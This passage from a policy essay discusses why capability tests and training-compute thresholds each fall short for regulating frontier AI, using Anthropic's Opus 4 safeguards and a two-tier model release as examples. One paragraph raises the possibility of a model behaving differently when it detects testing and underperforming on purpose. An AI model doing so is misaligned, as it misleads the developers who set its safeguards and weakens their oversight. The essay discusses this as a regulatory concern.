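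Such definitions are hard to write. Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction. To test for this, the company has to decide how much help is significant and what to compare it with, since an internet search also helps. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it introduced the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. That was a reasonable precaution, but even the company, with full access to the model, could not clearly determine whether it had crossed the threshold.

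Testers also have to draw out a model's full abilities. If they prompt it poorly, give it too little time or leave out useful software, it will fail at tasks that a more patient user could get it to complete. The 5- to 20-fold figure for improvements after training indicates how large the error could be. Tests can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. The order's definition allowed for this by including models that someone could "easily" modify to perform dangerous tasks, though a tester would then have to guess which modifications others might find.

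A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, and model outputs sometimes mention this possibility. Such a remark does not by itself mean that the model is concealing anything. But if a model performed below its actual ability on a test, its developers might make its safeguards too weak. Training compute avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves during testing.

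Capability tests also come too late to protect a model during training. The SAFE AI Act would require the tests before a company uses a model internally, but thieves could have stolen the weights by then. A law can base early security requirements on training compute and drop them if tests later find little risk. Heim and Koessler would permit this if the developer can have unnecessary precautions removed.

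### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two share the same underlying model. Fable is available to the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

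The two products have the same training compute, so a compute threshold covers either both or neither, even though a user seeking help with a cyberattack would find them very different. A capability threshold would also fail to distinguish them if testers examined only the model without its safeguards.

Treating both versions identically is correct for some purposes. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so the company needs to protect both equally against theft. Similarly, the revoked order counted a model as dangerous even if its developer offered it only with safeguards. But a regulator deciding who may use which version has to know how well the safeguards work and how carefully the company checks applicants. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* observes that the company frameworks and the computing rules both concentrate on what developers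 must do and contain little about who may obtain a capability. It proposes using the existing thresholds and evaluations to sort users into tiers of access. Licensing officers in the 1990s faced a similar decision when they had to assess a buyer as well as a machine.
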